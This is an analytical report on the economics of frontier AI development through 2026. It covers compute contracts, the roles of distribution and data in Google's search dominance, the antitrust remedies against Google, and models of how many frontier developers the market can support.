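OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. The table gives the largest contracts whose sizes are public. OpenAI's figures come from an estimate by the research firm Bernstein, reported in *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026). Anthropic's come from its share-offering documents, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

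| Supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | about $300 billion | – |
| Microsoft | about $250 billion | at least $44.9 billion, to 2033 |
| Amazon | about $138 billion | at least $110.0 billion, to 2036 |
| Google | – | at least $121.3 billion, to 2033 |
| SpaceX | – | up to $120.5 billion, to 2029 |
| CoreWeave, a specialist in renting out AI chips | up to $22.4 billion | – |

Anthropic expects to pay $125–150 billion for more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. It has also started leasing its own data centres, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). In November OpenAI added a six-year deal for 457 megawatts of computing on AMD's chips (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). That is nearly a quarter of the power capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

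AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) found that the two start-ups had signed for about nine tenths of all the contracted AI computing it could count. Microsoft was the third-largest buyer, at $70.9 billion. These totals include upper limits as well as firm commitments, so they overstate what the two start-ups must pay. Bernstein expects OpenAI to spend $614 billion by 2030 if every contract goes ahead, and $184 billion in 2031 alone. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026.

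The growth in OpenAI's compute weakens the claim that incumbents could get compute faster than anyone else. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it grew about seventeenfold, from 103,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. The companies that owned the chips could have kept them from start-ups only by agreeing among themselves, and each had good reason to rent to start-ups, especially if it also held shares in them. There was plenty of compute to rent, because the five AI developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

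But renting is expensive. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum sums even if it leaves the machines idle, while many of its own customers can cut their use with little or no notice. Anthropic has $69.8 billion of commitments due in the year from October 2026. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could manage one bad year but probably not several.

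Anthropic's contract with SpaceX carries a different risk because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period that ends in early 2027. SpaceX owns xAI, which competes directly with Anthropic, so a competitor could leave Anthropic with three months to replace computing worth about $3.1 billion a month.

Suppliers take risks as well. Oracle had to raise $20 billion before it could say its OpenAI contract was fully funded (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). If OpenAI can't pay, Oracle will be left with data centres it built for a single tenant.

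### Companies with chips and no leading model

Epoch AI has also estimated how much compute each developer used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025, whoever owned the chips.

| Developer | Compute used, million H100 equivalents | 90% range | Models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Tied for first |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Close behind |
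| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Tied for first |
| Meta's AI laboratory | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Behind |
| xAI (SpaceX) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Behind |

The three developers with the most compute also had the best models a year later. That favours the compute explanation, though with only five developers it would happen by chance one time in ten. Success also helps developers get more compute. Anthropic could sign its largest compute contracts only because its revenue had grown so much.

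Within the table, compute does not reliably predict who leads. Anthropic tied with OpenAI although it had used about two thirds as much compute. Anthropic's compute range overlaps almost entirely with Meta's, yet Meta's models trailed. Meta owned 2.3 million H100 equivalents, more than OpenAI rented, but it used about half of its chips to choose advertisements and posts for Facebook and Instagram.

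Before SpaceX bought it, xAI was the only independent AI developer that owned most of its chips. In 2026 it agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, to Anthropic, a competitor with better models and more paying customers. The data centre provided roughly half of the compute xAI had been using.

Microsoft was one of the largest owners of compute, but it is a weaker test of how far compute explains the outcome. Its contract with OpenAI discouraged it from building competing models until 2025, and it rented many of its chips to others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* rates the AI laboratories at Microsoft and Amazon as much less advanced than those at Google and Meta.

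### What DeepSeek did with less

DeepSeek came close to the leaders in January 2025 with far fewer chips, although the cost figure investors reacted to left out most of its spending. Training its V3 model took 2.788 million chip-hours. At the end of 2024 OpenAI had the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s, enough to supply that many chip-hours in about seven hours if DeepSeek's chips were as fast as H100s. In practice nobody can split one training run across so many chips, so the comparison shows only the difference in scale.

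In 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs, according to Epoch AI, and in 2025 about half of all its compute went to answering users. A company that follows a few months behind can skip many of the experiments, because the leaders have already shown which approaches work. If it publishes its model for others to run, it can also avoid much of the cost of serving users.

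DeepSeek shows that a company can build a good model without being a big technology company. It is much weaker evidence that a company can lead with little compute, because neither DeepSeek nor any other developer of open models had taken the lead by December 2026.

### Research staff as a rival explanation

Perhaps the leading companies had better researchers and got compute because of them. The entrants' early history supports this. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it had much less compute than Google, and Anthropic began with a group of researchers who had left OpenAI. Investors and cloud companies paid for the chips because of what these researchers could build.

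Compute, cash and research staff explain Google's history less well. Its researchers had invented the transformer, and it had more chips than anyone, yet OpenAI was first with a popular chatbot. A more likely explanation is Google's reluctance to risk search revenue, which Buchheit had predicted.

Research staff without compute did not succeed. All eight researchers who wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the transformer paper, had left Google by 2023. Some of them helped found Adept, Character.AI and Cohere, but none of these start-ups kept up with the leaders.

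Google recovered after it put its AI work under Demis Hassabis in 2023. Bergen and Purnell credit Hassabis with keeping important engineers who had offers of millions of dollars from rivals. Gemini 3 topped several public rankings when it came out in November 2025. The reorganisation changed how Google used its researchers and chips, and may have mattered as much as how many of each the company had.

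Then senior people began to leave again. 金融界's *AI领先优势遭质疑 Alphabet(GOOGL.US)较历史高点跌约15% 市值蒸发逾7000亿美元* (2026) reports that two important employees had gone to Anthropic and OpenAI by the summer of 2026. In August Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known engineers, left with several prominent colleagues to start a company. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman. On 5 August Alphabet's shares fell 4%, reducing its market value by about $186 billion. Gemini 3.5 Pro was already late, partly because Google was still trying to improve the model's programming ability.

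Gemini 4 Argon came within three points of the top score in October, after senior researchers had left Google. If a few such people determine which company leads, Google should have fallen further behind. It is too soon to dismiss that explanation, though, because a large model takes many months to develop and the people who left may have done much of the work on this one. Google's models in the second half of 2027 will be a better test.

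Meta tried to catch up by buying chips and hiring researchers, but it was still behind in December 2026, about a year and a half after the hiring began. It offered Ruoming Pang, a researcher at Apple, a package worth up to $200 million over several years. Paying that much to all 50 members of its new laboratory would have cost $10 billion, about 7% of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026. Researchers are expensive, but they cost little next to data centres, so a company that can afford the chips can nearly always afford to hire them.

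### Necessary or sufficient

Developers need access to a great deal of compute to stay among the leaders. None has managed without it, and Inflection, Adept and Character.AI gave up when they could not pay for the next model. Developers do not need to own the chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic have shown. Having chips is also not enough, since Meta and xAI have many and have not done as well.

Apple kept its core business with a capital budget of about $13 billion, so an incumbent did not need large amounts of compute to survive. It is harder to say whether large amounts were enough. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had them and survived, but each also had an established route to its customers, and no company had abundant compute without such a route for comparison.

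Compute probably mattered most for Google. To defend search, it had to generate AI answers for more than 2 billion people within about two years of launching AI Overviews. It would have struggled to rent that much capacity from companies that were short of it themselves.

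## How far distribution and data explain the outcome

Compute let Google show AI answers to billions of people, but only because those people already used Google. Many of them reached it through a default, the search engine that a browser or phone uses unless its owner changes the setting. Google paid browser makers, phone makers and mobile carriers more than $26 billion for default positions in 2021, and paid Apple alone about $20 billion in 2022, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

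Those payments might explain why Google kept its search business when chatbots arrived, and so might the data it gathered from those searches. The evidence is much stronger for the payments.

### Half of all searches

The US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected a monopoly by paying to be the exclusive default search engine. About 50% of American searches went through defaults covered by Google's contracts. Another 20% reached Google through copies of its Chrome browser that people had downloaded themselves. Google's share of searches rose from 80% in 2009 to 89% in 2020, and on phones it was almost 95%.

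Better technology did little for rivals that lacked wide distribution. Neeva, a start-up, built an AI-based search engine but closed because it could not get enough distribution. Microsoft believed that AI had made Bing as good as Google on desktop computers, yet no new company made Bing its default, and Mehta knew of no gain in its market share.

But the 50% figure measures where people searched, not why they used Google. Someone who searches with Google in Safari might have picked Google anyway. To find out how many would, researchers have to change people's defaults and watch what they do.

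### Paying people to use Bing

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran that experiment in the spring of 2024. They recruited Americans who searched on desktop or laptop computers and had them install a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The final sample was 1,461 people. At the start, 96% of participants searched mostly on Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to a control group or one of three treatments.

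| Treatment | What the researchers did | What Google users did |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice | Asked people to pick a default and showed them how to set it | 1.2% chose Bing |
| Switch bonus | Offered $10 to use Bing for 14 days, then asked them to pick a default | 58% switched, and 33% of those kept Bing |
| Default change | Offered $10 to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | 81% accepted, and 46% of those were on Bing two months later |

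Asking people to choose a search engine had almost no effect, so the trouble of changing a setting was not what kept them on Google. Trying Bing had a much larger effect. About 19% of the people offered $10 to use Bing for two weeks ended up choosing it (0.58 × 0.33), compared with 1.2% of those who chose without trying it. In an exit survey, two thirds of the people who kept Bing said it was better than they had expected.

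Inattention also mattered. Of the people who stayed on Bing after being paid to use it for only two days, 38% said they preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or could not be bothered.

In the model that Allcott and colleagues fitted to these results, 34% of people never reconsider their default, and the other 66%, the attentive users, choose whichever engine they think is better. About 2% of attentive Chrome users would pick Bing given what they now believe about it, and 18% would pick it if they knew it well. With Google as the default, Bing therefore gets about 1% of Chrome users (0.66 × 0.02). If Bing were the default, it would get everyone who never reconsiders plus the attentive users who prefer it once they know it well, or about 46% (0.34 + 0.66 × 0.18).

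In the model, which counts only Google and Bing, Google has 89% of the American desktop search market. If everybody paid attention, knew both engines and could switch without effort, its share would be 76%, so real preference accounts for about 76 of the 89 points. Accurate beliefs about Bing would alone remove nine of the other 13 points. Attention and easy switching without accurate beliefs would remove none, because most people would still choose Google based on their existing beliefs. Removing the last four points would require both changes.

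Making Bing the default in every browser would cut Google's share to 50%. Being the default adds fairly little to the share of a company people already prefer, but it could increase a rival's share greatly. On these estimates, much of what Google paid Apple for was keeping rivals from being the default.

The participants were younger and better educated than average, and the experiment left out phones, where defaults may be harder to change. Three of the five authors had worked at Microsoft Research and a fourth had consulted for Google in litigation, so it is hard to guess which company any bias would favor. A more serious limit is that participants chose between two similar search engines, so the experiment can't show whether a default keeps someone who wants a chatbot from switching to one.

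### Chatbots with and without a default

In 2022 OpenAI had no browser, phone or office suite to promote ChatGPT, but the chatbot had more than 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In December 2024 OpenAI put its share of American chatbot use at about 85%, according to evidence before the US District Court for the District of Columbia. Gemini had 7%, Claude had 3%, and Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot together had about 5%. Google's estimates for late March 2025 show a similar gap.

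| Chatbot | Queries a day, March 2025 | Existing route to users |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1.2 billion | None at launch |
| Meta AI | over 200 million | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
| Gemini | 140 million | Android phones, Google's other products |
| Grok | 75 million | X |
| DeepSeek | 50 million | None |
| Perplexity | 30 million | None at launch |

Microsoft's failure is the most striking. It had Windows, the Edge browser, Bing and the office suite that much of the world uses at work, and it could put Copilot in all of them. People still took their own questions to ChatGPT, and businesses were slow to buy Copilot. Meta could offer its chatbot to more than 3 billion people, but it got about a sixth as many queries as ChatGPT.

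ChatGPT got some help with distribution from Apple, which began building it into its devices in December 2024, but ChatGPT already had more than 100 million daily users by the end of that year. An economist who testified for Google said that most ChatGPT queries seemed to come from desktop computers, which Google's contracts with phone makers did not cover.

Google bought distribution for Gemini through a contract with Samsung that began in January 2025. It pays Samsung to install the app on its phones and have it open when someone holds down the side button or says "Hey Google". Samsung receives a monthly sum, a fee for each phone and a share of Gemini's revenue from those phones, and it remains free to offer other companies' assistants. Three months into the contract, Gemini still had less than an eighth of ChatGPT's queries.

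The Gemini app grew from about 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million that October and about a billion in 2026. Gemini was already a default on Samsung phones before this growth. Google released an image editor that became very popular in August 2025, and Gemini 3 followed in November. A better product is at least as likely a cause of the growth as the defaults, though Google's distribution probably sped it up.

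Distribution worked best where people did not have to choose anything. Google's AI Overviews reached billions of people by appearing on the search page they already used. The history of chatbots suggests that being the default protects a product much better against close substitutes, such as Bing, than against new kinds of products.

### Web text, private content and clicks

People who say that Google's data protects it may mean text from public web pages, the private material in users' accounts, or records of what users click.

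Developers train language models mainly on public web text, and Google has an unusually large copy of it. An internal document described Google's collection as much bigger than Common Crawl, a free archive whose latest release at the time held just over 3 billion documents. But other companies can collect web pages too, and a Google executive testified that few publishers block everyone except Google. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all found enough text to build strong models, so access to public text explains little about which companies succeeded.

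The effect of private content is harder to assess. Azoulay and colleagues listed non-public training data among six assets that would favour established companies. Google stores people's emails and documents, and Meta stores their messages and posts, but there is little public evidence that such material helped train a leading model. Meta has as much of it as any company, yet its models have trailed the leading ones.

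Users' conversations with chatbots are the private content most likely to have helped. OpenAI trains on consumers' conversations unless they opt out, and in 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on theirs. Neither company reveals how much this improves its models. If it helps a great deal, the early advantage belonged to an entrant, OpenAI, which had most of the conversations.

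Google's largest lead is in click records. One of its ranking systems learns from 13 months of them, an amount that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect. Yet Google does not use clicks in Gemini's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It considered using them but decided that the benefit did not justify it. Witnesses from Microsoft and OpenAI said that their companies did not use clicks this way either.

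Clicks can still help a chatbot indirectly. To answer questions about recent events, a chatbot looks up pages in a search index, a step called grounding. Google uses clicks to decide which pages to include in its index and how to rank them. OpenAI asked Google for access to its search results, and Google refused. Dissatisfied with other suppliers, OpenAI started building its own index, which it hoped would answer 80% of queries. Witnesses thought a company could reach 80% fairly soon, but the rare questions that make up the rest are much harder. In 2025 Judge Mehta nevertheless found that Google's models had no distinct advantage in factual accuracy.

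### The loop between use and quality

The usual argument for data is that it creates a feedback loop. A search engine with more users records more clicks. The company can learn from those clicks which results were useful and improve its ranking, and better results attract more users. Mehta found that this loop had helped give Google a lead no rival could close, particularly on rare queries.

The feedback loop between users and data is strong only if extra data noticeably improves the results and people switch in response. Allcott and colleagues estimated that both effects are small.

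The researchers followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often people clicked the top result. They estimate that the first 5,000 searches for a term raise the click rate by 6.1 percentage points, while the next 5,000 add only about 0.6 of a point. If Bing had Google's click data, its average click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%, or 13 more clicks in every 1,000 searches.

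For the second estimate, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some of the people paid to use Bing. They rated the results as less relevant, but Bing's share among them fell by only about 3.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The true effect could also be as large as nine points. When the researchers put both estimates into their model and simulated giving Bing the data, Google's market share stayed at 88.9%.

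They call this part of their work speculative, because it assumes that more data affects clicks only by changing which results appear. It also concerns Bing, which already has a lot of data. A small search engine has much more to gain, and the head of DuckDuckGo testified that Google's data could speed up DuckDuckGo's progress by years. Mehta added that Bing was much further behind on phones, so the data might help Bing more there.

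Better AI may be weakening the feedback loop between user data and search quality. RankEmbed, one of Google's newer ranking models, produced better results than earlier models after training on a hundredth as much data.

The evidence for the loop is even weaker for chatbots. If use led to a decisive advantage in quality, OpenAI should have moved further ahead of its competitors after 2024, when it had 85% of American use. Instead, Anthropic, which had 3% in 2024, had tied with it two years later. Anthropic may have learned more from each user, since programmers quickly find out whether code works. But by default it does not train on the work of its business customers, who provide most of its revenue.

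*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes another kind of loop. A company that builds a product on one developer's model learns that model's strengths and faults, and would have to learn again if it switched. This could keep customers from switching even if their use never improved the model. The paper assumes such learning and works out the consequences mathematically, so it is not evidence of how strong the effect is.

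### Distribution first, data second

The evidence is stronger for distribution than for data because researchers randomly changed people's defaults and still saw the effect two months later. The cases of Chegg and Stack Overflow, which relied on search engines for their visitors, also support the distribution explanation. Among the kinds of data, the evidence is strongest for clicks, which have a measurable but small effect on search, while the case for private content is mostly conjecture.

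Neither distribution nor data explains most of Google's share of search. Even in the model without any obstacles, three quarters of desktop searchers preferred Google to Bing. Mehta also credited Google's quality, steady innovation and brand. He said he could not attribute enough of its dominance to illegal conduct to justify breaking it up.

### How AI changed the remedy

Mehta had to decide what Google must do about its illegal contracts. No witness at the first trial, in 2023, had testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines, but the first witness at the 2025 hearing on remedies made generative AI a central subject. Lima-Strong (2025) observed in *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google* that little had suggested in 2020 that AI would matter so much to the case.

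The government wanted Google to sell Chrome and to stop paying for default placement. Mehta refused both requests on 2 September 2025. He let Google keep Chrome for reasons unrelated to AI: Google had not used its ownership of the browser to impose the illegal contracts, more than 80% of Chrome's users were outside the United States, and separating it from Google's systems would have been risky.

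AI contributed to Mehta's decision on payments, but his main concern was the harm a ban would do to the companies that received them. Mozilla feared that losing the money could put its Firefox browser out of business. A ban might also have made Google richer, by saving it billions of dollars a year while losing it few searches. Eddy Cue of Apple testified that Google was still the best choice for Apple's customers, so Apple would probably have kept it as the default without being paid.

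Mehta noted that investors had once considered search a hopeless market for start-ups but were now putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI companies that might threaten Google. This gave him "hope that Google will not simply outbid competitors" if better products appeared, though he admitted that predicting the future was "not exactly a judge's forte".

The forecast that AI would displace Google thus helped Google keep the right to pay for its position. But Mehta also used the threat from AI as a reason to widen the order. The order bars Google from making exclusive deals for either search or the Gemini app, and from making payment for one depend on placement of the other. Its partners must be free to change defaults every year.

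Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search index data once and certain click records at least twice. It has to sell them search results and search ads, largely on ordinary commercial terms. Mehta rewrote the definition of a competitor so that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity could qualify. He did not require Google to share the data used to train Gemini, because the government had not shown that this data gave Google's AI products an advantage.

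Sharma (2025), in *US Court's Remedies Not Enough Given Google Can Continue to Pay*, argued that Google's payments would keep the market closed for both search and AI services. Mehta had conceded part of this, since he expected most partners to keep choosing Google, and he said he might reconsider a ban on the payments if competition did not recover. The experiment gives Sharma some support, because people who never try another search engine rarely learn that they might like it.

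Mehta set the final terms on 5 December 2025, and they run for six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). Reason Foundation's *Google avoids court-ordered breakup as AI revitalizes competition* describes separate appeals against the monopoly ruling and the remedies, so the terms may not survive in their current form.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act already requires Google to offer rival search engines anonymised data on rankings, queries and clicks. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must share and whether chatbot companies qualify for it. Including them may matter more than helping Bing, because a company building its first search index has little click data of its own, and data from the first few thousand searches for a term improves results the most.

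## How many frontier developers the record suggests there will be

Google has held about 90% of the search market for years. Whether one company could hold as much of the market for AI models depends on how many developers can afford to keep building models close to the best. The number in December 2026 ranges from two to about nine, depending mainly on what counts as close.

### Counting by ability

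Epoch AI's Capabilities Index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale is arbitrary, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 7 points is roughly six months of progress.

The table gives each developer's best score among models released by mid-June 2026. The last column gives an estimate of the computing used to train one of that developer's models, not always its newest or largest, in units of 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. Most of these estimates come from Epoch AI, which calls several of them speculative.

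| Developer | Country | Best score | Points behind | Training compute of one model, 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | 161.3 | 0 | 6.6 (GPT-5) |
| Anthropic | US | 161.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Google | US | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5.0 (Gemini Ultra) |
| Meta | US | 154.6 | 6.7 | 3.8 (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| Alibaba | China | 153.2 | 8.1 | 1.5 (Qwen3-Max) |
| Z.ai | China | 152.7 | 8.6 | 0.44 (GLM-4.7) |
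| Moonshot | China | 151.4 | 9.9 | 0.58 (Kimi K2.5) |
| DeepSeek | China | 149.7 | 11.6 | 0.97 (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| xAI | US | 148.9 | 12.4 | 50 (Grok 4) |

Two developers were within a point of the top, four were within seven points, and all nine were within 14 points, or about a year of progress. The Chinese developers took fifth to eighth place. Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

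By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had raised the top score to 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October. That eight-point gap is just over the six-month cutoff, so a strict count by points gives two frontier developers. But no developer had reached 166 by mid-June, so Google was less than six months behind by the calendar, and counting by dates gives three. The counts differ because the best score rose by 13 points between June and November, which would have taken nearly a year at the old rate.

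On other tests, more companies would count as frontier developers. In July Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, put Moonshot's Kimi K3 within three points of Claude Fable 5 on its index. The firm's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which covers professional tasks, has Claude Opus 5.5 at 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each score is uncertain by about 26 points, so the three are effectively level. Harder tests can separate companies that score similarly elsewhere. On one of the tests in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which covers long professional tasks, GPT-6 Sol scored 17.1%, Kimi K3 13.4%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 6.9% and Mistral Large 3 zero.

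A fair estimate for December 2026 is therefore three to five developers within about six months of the lead. Meta and Moonshot are the doubtful cases, and Moonshot may look closer to the lead than it is if it tunes its open models to public tests.

### Counting by training compute

Several AI rules set their thresholds in training compute, because a company can check it before its model is finished. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Biden administration chose 10^26 for its AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025. The Trump administration dropped that framework in May, but California used the same number in a law it passed in September.

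At least six of the nine developers have trained a model above the European threshold, including one Chinese developer, Alibaba. DeepSeek V4 Pro falls 3% short of it. Grok 4 is the only model in the table above 10^26 operations. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have no published estimates but are almost certainly above that level too. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at best. If a training run gets 40% of that, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of more than 1.7 million H100s.

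The two definitions differ in which companies they include as well as how many. xAI ranks last of the nine by ability but first by estimated training compute. Its Grok 4 used perhaps eight times as much compute as GPT-5 and scored about three points lower. Z.ai and Moonshot are within a year of the lead by ability, yet their models in the table used about half the compute needed to meet the European threshold. A regulator that relied on compute alone would include xAI, which has fallen behind, and could miss Z.ai and Moonshot, which are catching up.

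At $2 per chip-hour, the rental price DeepSeek assumed, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and a run of 10^25 costs a tenth of that. As chips get cheaper, the number of companies above a fixed compute threshold grows every year, even if the number near the frontier stays the same.

### Three forecasts of concentration

While raising money in 2023, Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later generations. OpenAI was well ahead of Anthropic at the time.

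No leading developer has pulled far ahead of the others. GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, and Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Globaia, a website that charts AI progress, counts 12 changes of the leading developer by November 2026. Nearly all of these must have come after GPT-4's lead ended, so the leading developer has since changed about every three months.

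Anthropic's forecast looks more accurate for companies outside the leading group. In November 2024 the four highest-ranked developers were OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Two years later OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still lead, xAI has fallen behind, and no new company has taken its place. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, does not expect this to change quickly. Reflection AI, a start-up with plenty of money and chips, released a first model far behind the leaders. FutureSearch's median date for it to reach the frontier is October 2031, with a one-in-ten chance by June 2028. The main test of Anthropic's forecast will come in 2027 and 2028, when the later generations of models appear.

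Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj made a more cautious argument in 2024. They listed six complementary assets, such as non-public training data, that established companies controlled and newcomers would need. They expected a concentrated market in which newcomers would play subordinate roles, mostly building applications on incumbents' models. The market for the best models is concentrated, as they predicted. But the two leading developers are newcomers, and incumbents often build on newcomers' models. Microsoft, for example, sells office software that runs on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj wrongly assumed that companies with scarce assets would keep them to themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft found it more profitable to rent their chips to newcomers and take stakes in those companies.

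In September 2023, when GPT-4 was far ahead, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, who study the economics of AI, described a market with a single leader. In their revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra 2024), they counted 16 developers whose models had passed the original GPT-4. Competition had driven prices down until they barely covered the cost of running the models, and OpenAI had cut its price for a given amount of text by 92% in under 20 months.

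The sixteen developers had all passed a fixed mark, the score of the original GPT-4, which was 20 months old by then. On this ranking, which works like a chess rating, the original GPT-4 scored 1186 and OpenAI's newest model 1340, so people would prefer the newer model's answer about 71% of the time. A company level with the original GPT-4 was therefore far behind the leaders. The top four were much closer together, and OpenAI's model would beat fourth-placed Anthropic's only 58% of the time.

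Korinek and Vipra also noted that xAI had reached third place within 17 months of its founding, and took this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter. xAI later slipped, which suggests that getting near the front is easier than staying there. Korinek and Vipra warned that the high fixed cost of building models might concentrate the market later, and did not forecast that 16 developers would last. The top of the market has since concentrated roughly as they warned.

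### A simple model of entry

Economists have a standard way to estimate how many companies a market can support. Suppose, as economists often do, that customers spend the same total whatever the price. If they spend S a year on AI models and n equal developers share it, each has revenue of S/n. If each developer also decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given, it keeps a fraction 1/n of its revenue after paying to run its models. That fraction shrinks as n grows because more rivals mean lower prices. Each developer is left with S/n × 1/n, or S/n².

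It must use that to pay F, the yearly cost of developing a competitive model, which doesn't depend on how many customers the developer has. Developers can survive as long as S/n² is at least F, so the market can support at most about √(S/F) of them.

For example, if S is $100 billion and F is $4 billion, the market supports √(S/F) = √25 = 5 developers. Each earns $4 billion before fixed costs and breaks even. If a sixth joined, each would earn about $2.8 billion and lose money until one left.

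Because of the square root, the number of developers changes slowly. If F stays the same, the market must grow fourfold to support twice as many. If F doubles every year while S grows by half, the number falls by about 13% a year (√0.75 ≈ 0.87). A market that can support five developers can support only three after two years and two after five, even though it is more than seven times as large by then.

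### What the fixed cost really is

The figure for S is realistic. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a yearly rate of $108 billion, excluding other developers. The figure for F is much less certain. Matsuoka puts the cost of a leading training run at about $1.5 billion in 2026. If each developer made one such run a year and had no other fixed costs, the market could support eight developers.

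But a developer also pays for researchers, experiments and failed runs. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is close to $40 billion annualized, compared with $433 million in 2023. Some of that spending was for serving customers, so it counts as a running cost. If half went to development, F would be about $20 billion, and there would be room for only two developers.

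Matsuoka also projects the cost of a leading run in 2030. He assumes that the amount of computing it uses grows 2.5-fold a year while the cost of each operation falls by 25%, so the total cost grows 1.875-fold a year and reaches about $18 billion. If memory chips stay scarce, operations get only 10% cheaper each year, so the total grows 2.25-fold a year and reaches $38 billion. The table applies both growth rates to the illustrative F of $4 billion and assumes that the market grows fivefold.

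| Case | S, $ billion | F, $ billion | √(S/F) | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 100 | 4 | 5.0 | 5 |
| F is one training run in 2026 | 100 | 1.5 | 8.2 | 8 |
| F is half of Anthropic's compute spending | 100 | 20 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 2030, F grows 12-fold | 500 | 48 | 3.2 | 3 |
| 2030, F grows 25-fold | 500 | 100 | 2.2 | 2 |

The market would have to grow as fast as F to keep room for five frontier developers. In the milder case, that means growing by about 87% a year, to roughly $1.2 trillion by 2030.

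Matsuoka's projection may even be too low. It assumes that training compute grows 2.5-fold a year, but over the past decade it grew four- or fivefold a year. At fourfold growth and the same 25% saving, a training run would cost about $120 billion in 2030. Few companies could raise that much for a single model, so the growth would probably slow before then.

### Why rivals raise the fixed cost themselves

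The calculation so far assumes that technology sets F, as it sets the price of the smallest efficient factory. John Sutton, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that in many industries companies choose F themselves. They spend on research or advertising to make customers prefer their product, and the reward depends on the size of the market.

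Suppose $5 billion of extra research would win a developer another tenth of all sales. That share brings in only $2 billion a year in a $20 billion market, which makes the research a poor investment, but $20 billion a year in a $200 billion market. In the larger market, some developer will spend the money, and the others must follow or lose customers. When the market has grown tenfold again, the same reasoning justifies spending much more.

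F therefore rises with S, so a bigger market doesn't necessarily have room for more companies. If competition pushes each developer's fixed cost to 4% of the market, √(1/0.04), or five, developers can survive, whether the market is worth $100 billion or $10 trillion. If it pushes the cost to 11%, only three can.

Sutton tested the idea on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Industries with little advertising, such as salt and sugar, tended to be less concentrated in larger countries. But a few companies dominated the industries with heavy advertising, even in the largest countries.

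AI fits the heavy-spending group well, because customers pay much more for a better model and the cost of improving it doesn't depend on how many people use it. Research that makes a model better at programming often also makes it better at law or finance, so a specialist has few fields where it can avoid competing with a company that outspends it. If the market split into fields where research in one didn't help in the others, each could have its own leader and more developers would survive.

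Recent figures for Anthropic fit Sutton's account less well. Epoch AI finds that the company's compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year, while its revenue grew twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic has signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of future computing, which suggests that its costs will soon grow faster.

### Models and developers

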